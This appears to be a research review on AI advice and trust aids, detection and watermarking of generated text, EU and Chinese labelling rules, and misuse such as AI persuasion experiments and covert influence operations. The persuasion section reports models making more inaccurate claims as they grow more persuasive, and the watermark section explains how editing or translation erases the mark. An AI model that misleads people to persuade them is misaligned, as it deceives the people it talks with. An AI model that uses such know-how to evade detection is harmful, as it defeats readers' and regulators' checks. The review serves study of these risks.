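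The explanations came from a different AI. The researchers told participants that it would check each answer, but they had instructed it to justify the answer it received. It sometimes pointed out an error anyway. The study's result is a good reason to distrust one-sided explanations, but a model instructed to look for mistakes might do much better.

Citations seem to make both right and wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians who started with a wrong answer switched to right advice in 77% of cases when it had a supporting citation and 34% when it didn't. But those who started with the right answer resisted wrong advice in 35% of cases when it had a citation and 92% when it didn't.

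### Intending to check and actually checking

Many aids are meant to get people to check other sources, but it is much easier to change what people say about checking than what they do. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of two chatbot answers, one about a service or travel decision and the other about sleep and tiredness. Half of the participants saw each answer with source labels and a note that it might be incomplete and was worth checking with authoritative sources or professionals.

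The cues raised people's intention to verify from 4.41 to 4.72 on a seven-point scale, and the answers were no harder to read. Participants could also open a panel with information about sources, and 42% of those shown the cues did so, compared with 27% of the others. This result was inconclusive after adjustment for differences between the groups (*p* = 0.07). The panel held only a short neutral text, so opening it wasn't real verification.

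Neither answer contained an error, so the study can't show whether the cues would help anyone catch one. The source labels were also generic, such as "authoritative source A", and didn't lead to real sources. Yu and colleagues chose them to avoid implying that anyone had verified the answers, but a product that copied them would appear to offer evidence without providing any. In this study, at least, the cues as a whole slightly lowered people's trust in the answers.

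People can overstate how much they checked, even when they are describing what they have already done. In the study of hedges by Kim and colleagues, participants said they had based their answer on reading the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, but they opened a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the titles. People who saw first-person hedges also reported more web searches for the hedged answers, but their recorded clicks on the assistant's links didn't increase.

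Inviting people to test an assistant themselves can backfire. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 Americans to look for problematic or unfair responses from a chatbot. Participants often failed to find the faults they expected. Overall, they trusted the chatbot more afterwards, whether or not they had found any faults.

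### The aids compared

Only the disclaimer on law questions and the explanations matched to trust moved both kinds of acceptance in the right direction. The disclaimer result may be a fluke, and matching explanations to trust requires trust ratings that real assistants don't have. In the table, arrows run from acceptance without the aid to acceptance with it, and "n.s." marks a change that wasn't statistically significant. Rates from different studies aren't comparable because the tasks differed and some studies counted only cases where the person had first disagreed with the advice.

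| Aid | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Cost in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-person hedge (Kim and colleagues) | 56% → 48% (exploratory) | 92% → 89% (exploratory) | 2.0 → 2.2 minutes (n.s.) |
| Impersonal hedge (Kim and colleagues) | 67% → 52% (exploratory) | 95% → 83% (exploratory) | 1.8 → 2.2 minutes |
| Confidence labels (Fregosi and colleagues) | Not measured against no labels | Not measured against no labels | Not reported |
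| Score for the whole answer (Villavicencio and colleagues) | Up 3 to 9 points (n.s.) | Down 5 to 6 points (n.s.) | No significant change |
| Scores for steps (Villavicencio and colleagues) | Up 0 to 3 points (n.s.) | Down less than 1 point (n.s.) | No significant change |
| Shaded words (Villavicencio and colleagues) | Up 6 to 11 points | Up 6 points | No significant change |
| Disclaimer, law questions (Bo and colleagues) | 56% → 44% (borderline) | 66% → 71% (n.s.) | Little or none |
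| Highlighted words, law questions (Bo and colleagues) | 56% → 38% | 66% → 52% (n.s.) | Longer |
| Implied answer, law questions (Bo and colleagues) | 56% → 37% | 66% → 58% (n.s.) | Longer |
| Explanations matched to trust, Llama test (Srinivasan and Thomason) | 56% → 42% when trust was high | 35% → 56% when trust was low | Not reported |
| Pause when trust was high (Srinivasan and Thomason) | Fell | Not reported separately | 10 seconds |
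| Three paragraphs instead of the full article (Irons and colleagues) | 26% → 19% (derived) | 91% → 84% (derived) | 46 → 33 seconds |
| Model's explanation instead of the full article (Irons and colleagues) | 26% → 60% (derived) | 91% → 98% (derived) | 46 → 25 seconds |
| Source labels and a reminder to check (Yu and colleagues) | Not measured | Not measured | Not reported |

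## Can readers recognise generated text, and what does labelling achieve?

People who ask a chatbot a question know that a machine wrote the answer. If someone pastes that answer into a product review, a job application or a news article, readers have to judge for themselves where it came from.

### Casual readers and frequent users

Most people are bad at recognising generated text. In six experiments reported in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022), 4,600 people tried to tell generated self-descriptions from human ones in professional, hospitality and dating profiles. They were right 50% to 52% of the time, which *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) compares to flipping a coin.

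The participants consistently took first-person pronouns, contractions and family topics as signs of a human author, but models use all of these too. Jakesch and colleagues showed that relying on these cues makes people's judgements predictable, so a model can exploit them to write text that seems more human than human writing.

Newer studies have mostly had similar results. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that only 2 of 24 results for text were statistically better than chance. But this count understates people's accuracy, because Ramos based the margins of error on the number of raters, and 12 of the 21 text studies had 21 raters or fewer. In one, two assessors of applicants to a physiotherapy course recognised generated personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but with only two raters, even a perfect score couldn't have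 counted as better than chance. Still, several of the larger studies also found accuracy close to 50%, and the average for application statements and academic writing, weighted by sample size, was only 58%.

People seem to recognise generated text better when they know a machine might be involved. In a study of 21 women that Ramos includes, those who knew their chat partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't know.

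Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, report that 1,054 people couldn't distinguish generated news from human news, but this is weak evidence because about 98% of the texts were generated. Fewer than 50 of the 2,318 judgements can have been about human writing, too few to reveal anything but a large difference. (The paper's figures also conflict, since it says that everyone judged at least five texts, which would make more than 5,000 judgements.)

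People who write with language models may do much better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to judge English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words and explain their decisions. The first batch had 30 articles from American publications and 30 that GPT-4o wrote under the same titles:

| Readers | Generated articles recognised | Human articles wrongly flagged | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
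| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four who rarely or never wrote with language models | 56.7% | About 52% | 4.0 |
| Five who often did | 92.7% | About 4% | 4.4 |

The inexperienced readers were almost as confident as the experienced ones. They treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of a machine. The experienced readers knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and noticed formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The majority vote of the five experienced readers misclassified only one of 300 articles.

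A single expert could be much less reliable than the group. One of the five recognised only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer model, and none of those it had written to sound more human. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch. Russell and colleagues had recruited four of the five because they resembled an early top performer, so the results show what some people can do rather than how well frequent users generally do. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) reports another experiment, in which people who often used language models did no better than others. Editing generated text for a living may teach people more about its style than everyday chatbot use does.

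### Software that recognises text

Software now does better than almost all readers. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models a single document and asked who had written it. Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram 4.1, a commercial program trained for the task and made by a company that employs one of the researchers, also recognised 97% and flagged none of the human texts. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 94% when asked who wrote the prose in a smaller sample, on which GPT-4o had scored only 55% in 2024.

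Mixed authorship is harder to recognise. The leading models detected that a model had rewritten or polished a person's text in about 77% to 81% of cases. Some of those edits changed only about 2% of the words, so it is debatable whether classifying such a text as human-written is an error.

The low false-alarm rate applies to English documents averaging about 750 words. Desai and colleagues excluded other languages because they suspected that some of the supposedly human texts were machine translations. Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had classified as human-written, though nobody knows whether a model wrote the flagged articles.

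The same skill threatens anonymity. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer behind 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews for a machine-learning conference from the text alone. Models that can catch a cheating student may therefore also be able to identify a whistleblower.

### How a low error rate still produces many false accusations

A detector that is rarely wrong can still accuse many people if it checks a great many human texts. Let *b* be the share of texts that a model generated, *t* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human texts that it wrongly flags (its false-positive rate). The share of its accusations that are false is

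$$\frac{f(1-b)}{f(1-b) + t\,b}$$

Suppose a university checks 100,000 essays, of which a model wrote 5,000, with a detector that catches 97% of generated text:

| False-positive rate | Generated essays caught | Human essays flagged | False share of accusations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 4,850 | 3,800 | 44% |
| 1% | 4,850 | 950 | 16% |
| 0.5% | 4,850 | 475 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 4,850 | about 10 | 0.2% |

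Even a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag the work of 950 out of 95,000 honest students. If only 1% of the essays were generated, about half of those it flagged would be honest work. The risk also accumulates for each student. If errors are independent, a student who hands in 100 pieces of honest work has a 63% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once.

A false positive rate of 0.01% would produce very few wrongful flags at a university but many on a large social network. If people write 100 million posts a day, the network would wrongly flag 10,000 of them. Posts are also much shorter than the documents in the test, so the real rate could be higher. Even Pangram's perfect record on 9,687 texts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03%.

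In May 2026, critics accused the eventual overall winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Desai and colleagues recount that *Granta*, the magazine that published the story, investigated by asking Claude whether AI had written it, and that many people mocked the magazine for doing so. The author was cleared of misconduct before winning. A detector's verdict can be a good reason to ask for drafts and notes, but an accused writer cannot examine the calculation behind it.

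### How a statistical watermark works

A provider can make detection easier by marking the text while the model writes it. A well-known method, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, changes how the software picks each token:

1. The software puts the previous token and a secret key into a function that divides the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. The division looks random, but the same token and key always produce the same one.
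2. The software raises the probability of every green token. Red tokens remain possible.
3. The software picks a token using the new probabilities, then repeats the process with a new division.

Suppose the model has written "The plan is a" and four words could come next. The software multiplies the green probabilities by three and then scales all four so that they add up to 100%:

| Next word | Colour | Original probability | New probability |
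| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| good | Red | 40% | 22% |
| sound | Green | 30% | 50% |
| sensible | Red | 20% | 11% |
| solid | Green | 10% | 17% |

The chance of a green word has risen from 40% to 67%. A reader wouldn't notice, because "sound" is as natural here as "good". Uuk (2026) writes in *The Watermarking Era* that experts reject critics' claim that watermarks make generated writing worse.

To check a text, someone with the key recreates the division for each token and counts the green ones. They don't need the model itself. In text without the watermark, about half of the tokens should be green by chance. The usual score measures how far the count is above that:

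$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

*G* is the number of green tokens and *T* the total number. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation in the count. Suppose that 65% of the tokens in a watermarked text are green:

| Text | Green tokens | *z* | Chance of such a high count without a watermark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 tokens | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 |
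| 20 tokens | 13 | 1.3 | 1 in 8 |
| 200 tokens, half of them rewritten by a person | 115 | 2.1 | 1 in 50 |

Longer texts are easier to identify because chance variation is smaller relative to their length. If a provider requires a score of at least 4 before it calls a text generated, a text in which 65% of the tokens are green must be about 180 tokens long. Many emails and most social media posts are shorter.

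Editing weakens the signal because the new words are green only about half the time. In the last row, the 100 original tokens still contain 65 green ones, but the 100 new tokens contain only about 50. With this mix, the text would need about 700 tokens to reach a score of 4. A translation replaces every word, so its share of green tokens falls to about half and this kind of watermark disappears.

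The method also works poorly where one next word is far more likely than any other. If "Paris" has a probability of 99.9% after "The capital of France is", making the green alternatives three times as likely hardly changes the output. Poems and essays can therefore carry a stronger watermark than lists of facts, quotations or computer code.

### Watermarks, classifiers and logs

Pangram is a classifier, a program that has learned to recognise the typical style of generated text. A provider could also log everything its model writes and let people search the log for matches. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) describe all three options in *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* and say that logs appear to withstand paraphrasing better.

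| Method | Needs the provider's help | Main strength | Main weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watermark | Yes | The chance of a false alarm can be calculated | Weak on short, edited or translated text |
| Classifier | No | Works on text from many models | Can fail on new models and unusual human styles |
| Provider's log | Yes | Can find a paraphrased passage | The provider must store users' private text |

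A log would also need protection against snooping, because someone could search it to find out whether a colleague's resignation letter came from a chatbot. Watermarks and logs cover only the models of participating providers, so if a search finds nothing, another company's model may still have written the text.

Classifiers avoid that problem, but their quality varies and they need updating as new models appear. In tests by Russell and colleagues, the commercial detector GPTZero caught every article written by GPT-4o, but only 47% of those that o1-pro had written to sound more human, while Pangram caught 90% of them. An organisation that makes decisions about people should know how well its detector works on the kind of text they write, and not rely only on the best advertised figure.

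### What a label of origin changes

Even a perfect detector would only reveal who or what wrote a text. Learning that a model wrote a statement should lower readers' trust in it only if generated text in that setting is wrong more often than human text. If 5% of the statements on a website are false whether a person or a model wrote them, a reader who rejects everything labelled as AI-generated rejects 19 true statements for every false one.

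Labels do seem to cause this kind of blanket doubt, although the effect is small. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, participants rated either the accuracy of 16 headlines or their willingness to share them. Half of the headlines were true, and ChatGPT had written half of the true ones and half of the false ones. Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered ratings by 2.7 percentage points. The drop was similar whether the headline was true or false, and whether ChatGPT or a person had written it. Labelling a headline as false lowered ratings by 9.3 points.

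The second experiment helps explain the doubt. Some participants were told that "AI-generated" meant that a journalist had written the article and AI had improved its style, or that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. The label had no significant effect on their ratings. It did lower ratings among those told that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, and by about as much among those given no explanation. Without an explanation, people evidently assume that nobody supervised the AI.

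The result holds in a more representative sample. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 randomly selected British adults an article about universal basic income. A note at the end saying ChatGPT had generated the article lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. The note also reduced readers' interest in the policy, but didn't significantly change their support for it.

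In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured 1,601 Americans' support for a policy before and after they read an argument for it. GPT-4o wrote all the arguments, on topics such as paying college athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the argument, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Support rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale.

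The AI label did not significantly change the persuasive effect compared with no label. The estimated difference was a gain of 0.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.7 to a gain of 2.0, so the label might have removed up to about a sixth of the effect, but probably not much more. About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so people hadn't overlooked it. However, calling the model an "expert" may have made the label less off-putting, and the researchers chose topics on which few people had firm views.

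The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports mixed results from other studies of persuasion. In one experiment, people judged arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. But an argument that people judge unpersuasive may still change their views, and Gallegos and colleagues measured changes in views.

Labels might make false text more believable. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, had 433 Chinese readers rate the credibility of eight generated posts about food and health, half of them false. Some posts had a red label at the top warning that a detector had identified the content as AI-generated. The label lowered ratings of true posts by 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised ratings of false ones by about 0.7. Without labels, readers rated true posts about 0.8 points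 higher than false ones, but with labels they rated the two about the same.

Lin and Zhang suggest that people see machines as objective, which makes false claims look factual, but also as cold, which counts against careful explanations. The result comes from only eight posts and conflicts with the other experiments, so it should be replicated before anyone relies on it. Even so, none of these studies found that an origin label helped people tell true text from false.

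### Unlabelled text

If some generated content carries a label, readers may assume that people made the rest. Altay and Gilardi tested for this with headlines and found no significant effect on the unlabelled ones, even when half of the generated headlines had no label.

There is more evidence with images that labelling some items makes the unlabelled ones seem more authentic. In Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, the increase was slight, about a fifth of the amount by which a label lowered the perceived authenticity of its own image. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same effect in two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political posts. Labels on generated images also reduced belief in the accompanying posts, even when the claims were true.

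Readers who hear that the law requires labels on generated text may take a missing label as a sign of a human author. In Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, all participants read beforehand that any generated headlines would be labelled, and seeing labels still had no significant effect on how they rated the unlabelled ones. But because every group read this notice, the experiment can't show whether the notice itself made unlabelled headlines more credible.

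The origin of a text matters when readers rely on who the author is. A teacher marks an essay to find out what the student can do, and a restaurant review is worth reading only if the reviewer ate there. In such cases, a label saying the text was generated corrects a false belief about the author, even if every sentence is accurate. For medical advice or a news report, a reader would learn more from a list of sources or the name of a person who had checked the text than from a label.

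### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has made disclosure of origin a legal duty. Article 50 of its AI Act contains three rules that matter for text, which Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) summarises:

- **Conversation:** providers must design systems that deal directly with people, such as chatbots, so that people know they are dealing with an AI.
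- **Marking:** providers must mark generated output in a format that software can read, so that others can detect its origin.
- **Public-interest text:** deployers who publish generated text on matters of public interest must label it visibly. (A similar rule covers deepfakes, which are realistic but fake images, sound or video.)

All three rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

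The exceptions are broad. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July, providers don't have to mark grammar corrections, light polishing or translations, but they must mark summaries and substantial rewrites. Publishers don't have to label public-interest text if a person has genuinely reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, but a quick routine approval doesn't count as review.

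Article 50's editorial exception lets a newspaper publish a generated article without a label after an editor has checked it. A label should therefore mean that a model wrote the text and nobody took proper responsibility for it, and Altay and Gilardi found that people already assume something close to this. The exception could make the label a better warning about accuracy, even though the law presents it as information about origin. But readers can't assume that unlabelled text is human-written, though a headline such as Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026) might suggest they can. Careless or dishonest publishers also have the most reason to leave the label off.

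The machine-readable mark is meant to help in those cases, but readers can't see it without software. On 10 June 2026, the European Commission announced a voluntary code with practical rules for this (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*). Companies that sign must generally combine digitally signed metadata with a hidden watermark, because the Commission and its advisers concluded that no single technique is good enough. They must also offer detection tools, usually for free, and make watermark detection work across companies' systems by 2 February 2027. Deployers who sign agree to put a clear label where people first see the content.

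Plain text is the hardest kind of content to mark. It can't carry embedded metadata, so the code sets simpler requirements for it. Faegre Drinker notes that there are still few robust ways to mark text. Uuk reported in August that Anthropic had set out how it would mark Claude's text.

Enforcement has barely begun. Poland's AI office started work on 28 October and was the first national enforcement body of its kind in the EU, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). It can inspect companies, order them to correct violations or stop using a system, and impose fines. On 2 December, neither 凤凰网 nor Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, mentioned any fine for unmarked or unlabelled content. The technical standards for marking were still unfinished, so a company could reasonably be unsure what its mark had to look like.

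### China's rules

China required marks earlier and gives platforms a larger role. Knott and colleagues describe a 2022 law under which providers of "deep synthesis" services must attach symbols to the content those services produce or edit. More detailed measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, took effect in September 2025 and require both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata.

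Platforms in China must check uploads for the hidden label and tell readers when content is, or appears to be, generated. Users must also declare generated content when they post it. Article 50 does not require platforms to check posts in this way. The Chinese approach may catch more unlabelled generated content, but it exposes more people to the false accusations described above, since a platform may mark a human post as "suspected" AI content. Plain text loses its metadata when someone copies it, so platforms then have to rely on users' declarations or on classifiers.

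The exceptions differ too. In China, a user can ask a provider for output without the visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. The record helps investigators trace the text later, but it doesn't help readers.

### Detection as a condition of release

In 2023, Knott and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, under which a company could not release a new state-of-the-art model until it had demonstrated a reliable way to detect the model's output. The company would also have to give the public a free tool that shows whether the model wrote all or part of a text. It could use watermarks, classifiers, logs or some combination. They wrote the proposal for the social media project of the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative, but it expresses only their own views.

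Knott and colleagues mainly argue that labels depend on the honesty of whoever spreads the text. Someone can copy a chatbot's answer and leave out the label, so readers need their own tool for detecting generated text. Teachers could use it to check essays, and social networks to find covert influence campaigns. Knott and colleagues also expect that a legal requirement would make companies compete to build better detectors, which they otherwise have little reason to do.

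OpenAI set a partial precedent in 2019 when it released GPT-2 in stages, from February to November, while it and outside partners studied the risks, including how well people and software could recognise the model's text. Software was about 95% accurate on texts of around 200 words, but accuracy could be as low as 74% for versions adapted to a particular subject. OpenAI never made detection a formal condition of release, and it didn't repeat the staged process for GPT-3 or GPT-4.

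Those figures show why "reliable" needs a definition. If 95% accuracy means 5% errors on both human and generated text, half of the accusations in the university example would be false. Knott and colleagues do not specify the required accuracy, which developers the rule would cover, or how it would treat text that people and models write together. A rule that set a minimum accuracy would impose a duty to test and to meet that standard. It would become approval regulation if an authority had to accept the evidence before release.

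Requiring a detector as a condition of release looks more feasible now than in 2023. Third-party classifiers recognise nearly all fully generated text with very few false alarms, at least in long English documents. Because they work without the provider's help, they also weaken the case for the requirement. But they may fail on the next model, and the requirement would ensure that a detector was ready on the day of release.

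A tool that recognises only one company's model is harder to build. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of texts from any of eight other developers. It usually mistook text by the Chinese model Kimi K3 for Claude's. A classifier meant to recognise only Claude might make the same mistake, which could lead people to blame the wrong company. A watermark or a log would avoid this, though a watermark would still be hard to detect in short or heavily edited text.

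The rule would also leave out models that aren't state of the art. Someone who wants to flood a website with fake reviews doesn't need the best model, because many readers can't recognise the output of much weaker ones. The developer of an open-weight model can't guarantee a watermark, because whoever runs the model controls the software that picks the tokens. The developer also can't log what other people generate on their own computers, so classifiers are the only option left for detecting the text.

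The EU's code already contains the most practical part of the proposal, free detection tools that work across companies. The remaining difference is whether a provider must prove before release that its tool works. This requirement seems a modest burden for large commercial providers, if the standard limits false accusations and applies only above a stated text length. A regulator shouldn't demand a high detection rate for heavily edited text, since no current method could guarantee one, but it could require the provider to publish how quickly detection declines as people edit the text.

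## How is generated text misused, and with what effect?

Knowing where a text came from matters most when someone is using it to deceive. Misuse is deliberate, in that the person who orders the text knows it is false, hides who is behind it or wants it to hurt somebody. A lawyer who cites a case that a chatbot invented has usually made an honest error, because he believed the chatbot and didn't check. Misused text can also be accurate, as when a government's agent publishes a well-sourced article under an invented name.

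Most misuse of generated text is propaganda, fraud and impersonation, or harmful advice and encouragement. A more accurate model makes fewer unintentional errors but does not necessarily reduce misuse.

### Persuasion experiments

GPT-3, a model from 2020, could already write effective propaganda. In a 2024 study, Goldstein and colleagues had it write its own versions of articles from covert foreign propaganda campaigns. Among Americans who read no article, 24% agreed with the propaganda's main claims, compared with 47% of those who read the originals and 44% of those who read GPT-3's versions.

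Newer experiments study conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest, which had 76,977 British participants. In each persuasive conversation, one of 19 models tried to persuade a participant of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The effect is the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

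Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o shifted people's views by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Model size and personal data mattered less than many people had feared. A model trained with ten times the computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive, and giving the model information about the user added only 0.4. Telling the model to argue from facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found little benefit from tailoring, but in their experiments interactive messages weren't clearly better than a generic one either. The British study is stronger evidence on interactive messages,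 because its sample is large enough to reliably detect a three-point difference.

Checkers rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions to argue from facts | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
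| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Training on successful conversations (open models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Instructions to make up facts | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The last row suggests that the false claims were a by-product. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate its information, and it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. A model that has to produce many facts quickly probably runs out of accurate ones.

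They estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. It would produce 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with a study average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

### Voters and candidates

Talking with a language model can shift voters' opinions of candidates. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. The American experiment included 2,306 people before the 2024 vote. Czarnek told Science in Poland that the model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale,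 and the one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. These shifts are about four times those measured for political advertisements in 2016 and 2020. About a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature* by Vargiu and Nai (2025).

Most people moved a little on the scale and would still have voted as before, so a shift of 3.9 points doesn't mean that 3.9% of voters changed sides.

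In Canada, with about 1,500 participants, the effect was nearly three times the American one. According to Scientific American, the largest shift was among about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. This is probably because fewer people had firm views on psychedelics than on Trump.

As in the British study, using facts and evidence was the most persuasive approach, and most of the claims were accurate. But in all three countries, models supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told every model to stick to the facts.

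### Models against professional persuaders

A persuasive model adds little to a campaign that already has good human persuaders, unless it is better than they are. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI is better, offering prizes of up to £1,000 to the best humans. The debaters among the human participants had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

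| Persuader | Shift in political attitudes (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Online workers who had done best in a tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The models' advantage came from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

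The people being persuaded couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Steyvers and colleagues found the same poor discrimination with exam answers, but in these conversations someone had chosen the conclusion in advance.

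One experiment measured donations instead of opinions, letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a chat. Compared with a neutral conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and an AI model increased them by 21.3 pence.

Most of the influence faded. When the researchers contacted participants in the political experiments again after five to ten months, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

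These experiments show how a model can affect people who are paid to have a political conversation with it. Conversations in the 2026 experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people would talk to a stranger's chatbot for that long. In the election experiments, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, though that may have made them more resistant.

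For a campaign, the size of the audience probably matters more than the quality of the argument. GPT-4o's conversations were about 1.5 times as persuasive as its written message, so 1,500 people reading the message would have changed their views about as much in total as 1,000 people having the conversation. A campaign would do better with the written message if it could find ten times as many people to read it, but a language model doesn't make finding readers much easier.

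### Covert campaigns

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years and rates each on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads. The scale runs from 1, for an operation that stays within one community on one platform, to 6, for one that provokes concrete action, such as a change of policy.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian operation. The next table sets them beside three earlier cases, for which the details come from OpenAI, CyberScoop and the Council on Foreign Relations:

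| Operation | Reception | OpenAI's rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Newstop Africa", a fake news brand | 172 followers on X and at most four reposts; about 255,000 views for 50 YouTube videos | 3 at first |
| Two China-linked campaigns, one of them against American data centres | Little attention outside their own accounts | 1 and 2 |
| A fake think tank that praised Russia | Few views for most posts | Low 3 |
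| Iranian comments on social media | Few likes, views or replies | 2 |
| Iranian articles under invented names | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| Russian operation in Latin America | Official denials and a response from a European politician | 5 |

In the Iranian case, the same operators used ChatGPT in two ways, which makes it almost a controlled comparison. They had it write batches of comments in English and Persian, which hardly anyone noticed. They also had it polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and emails offering the articles to editors. They signed these with the names of seven invented journalists. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that one of the outlets had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook.

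Volume can't explain the articles' greater success. They appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, which works out at fewer than seven a month, a rate that one human writer could manage. ChatGPT's main contribution was probably the English. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago to write text that real outlets accepted. The articles then borrowed the reputation of the outlets that ran them. The Middle East Monitor, for example, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. (Editors weren't always involved. One persona posted in a section of the American site Daily Kos where anyone can publish without review.)

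The Russian operation used generated text even less. Its operators controlled a supposed research centre in Latin America through an invented person called Mia Clark. The centre's local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for, and much of what it published was their own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior.

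They also generated fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. At least some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. *OpenAI 揭發俄羅斯伊朗假記者 AI 虛假身分滲透西方媒體* (何, 2026) mentions a false video about Ecuador recruiting its citizens to fight for Ukraine, and fake audio that circulated during protests in Bolivia.

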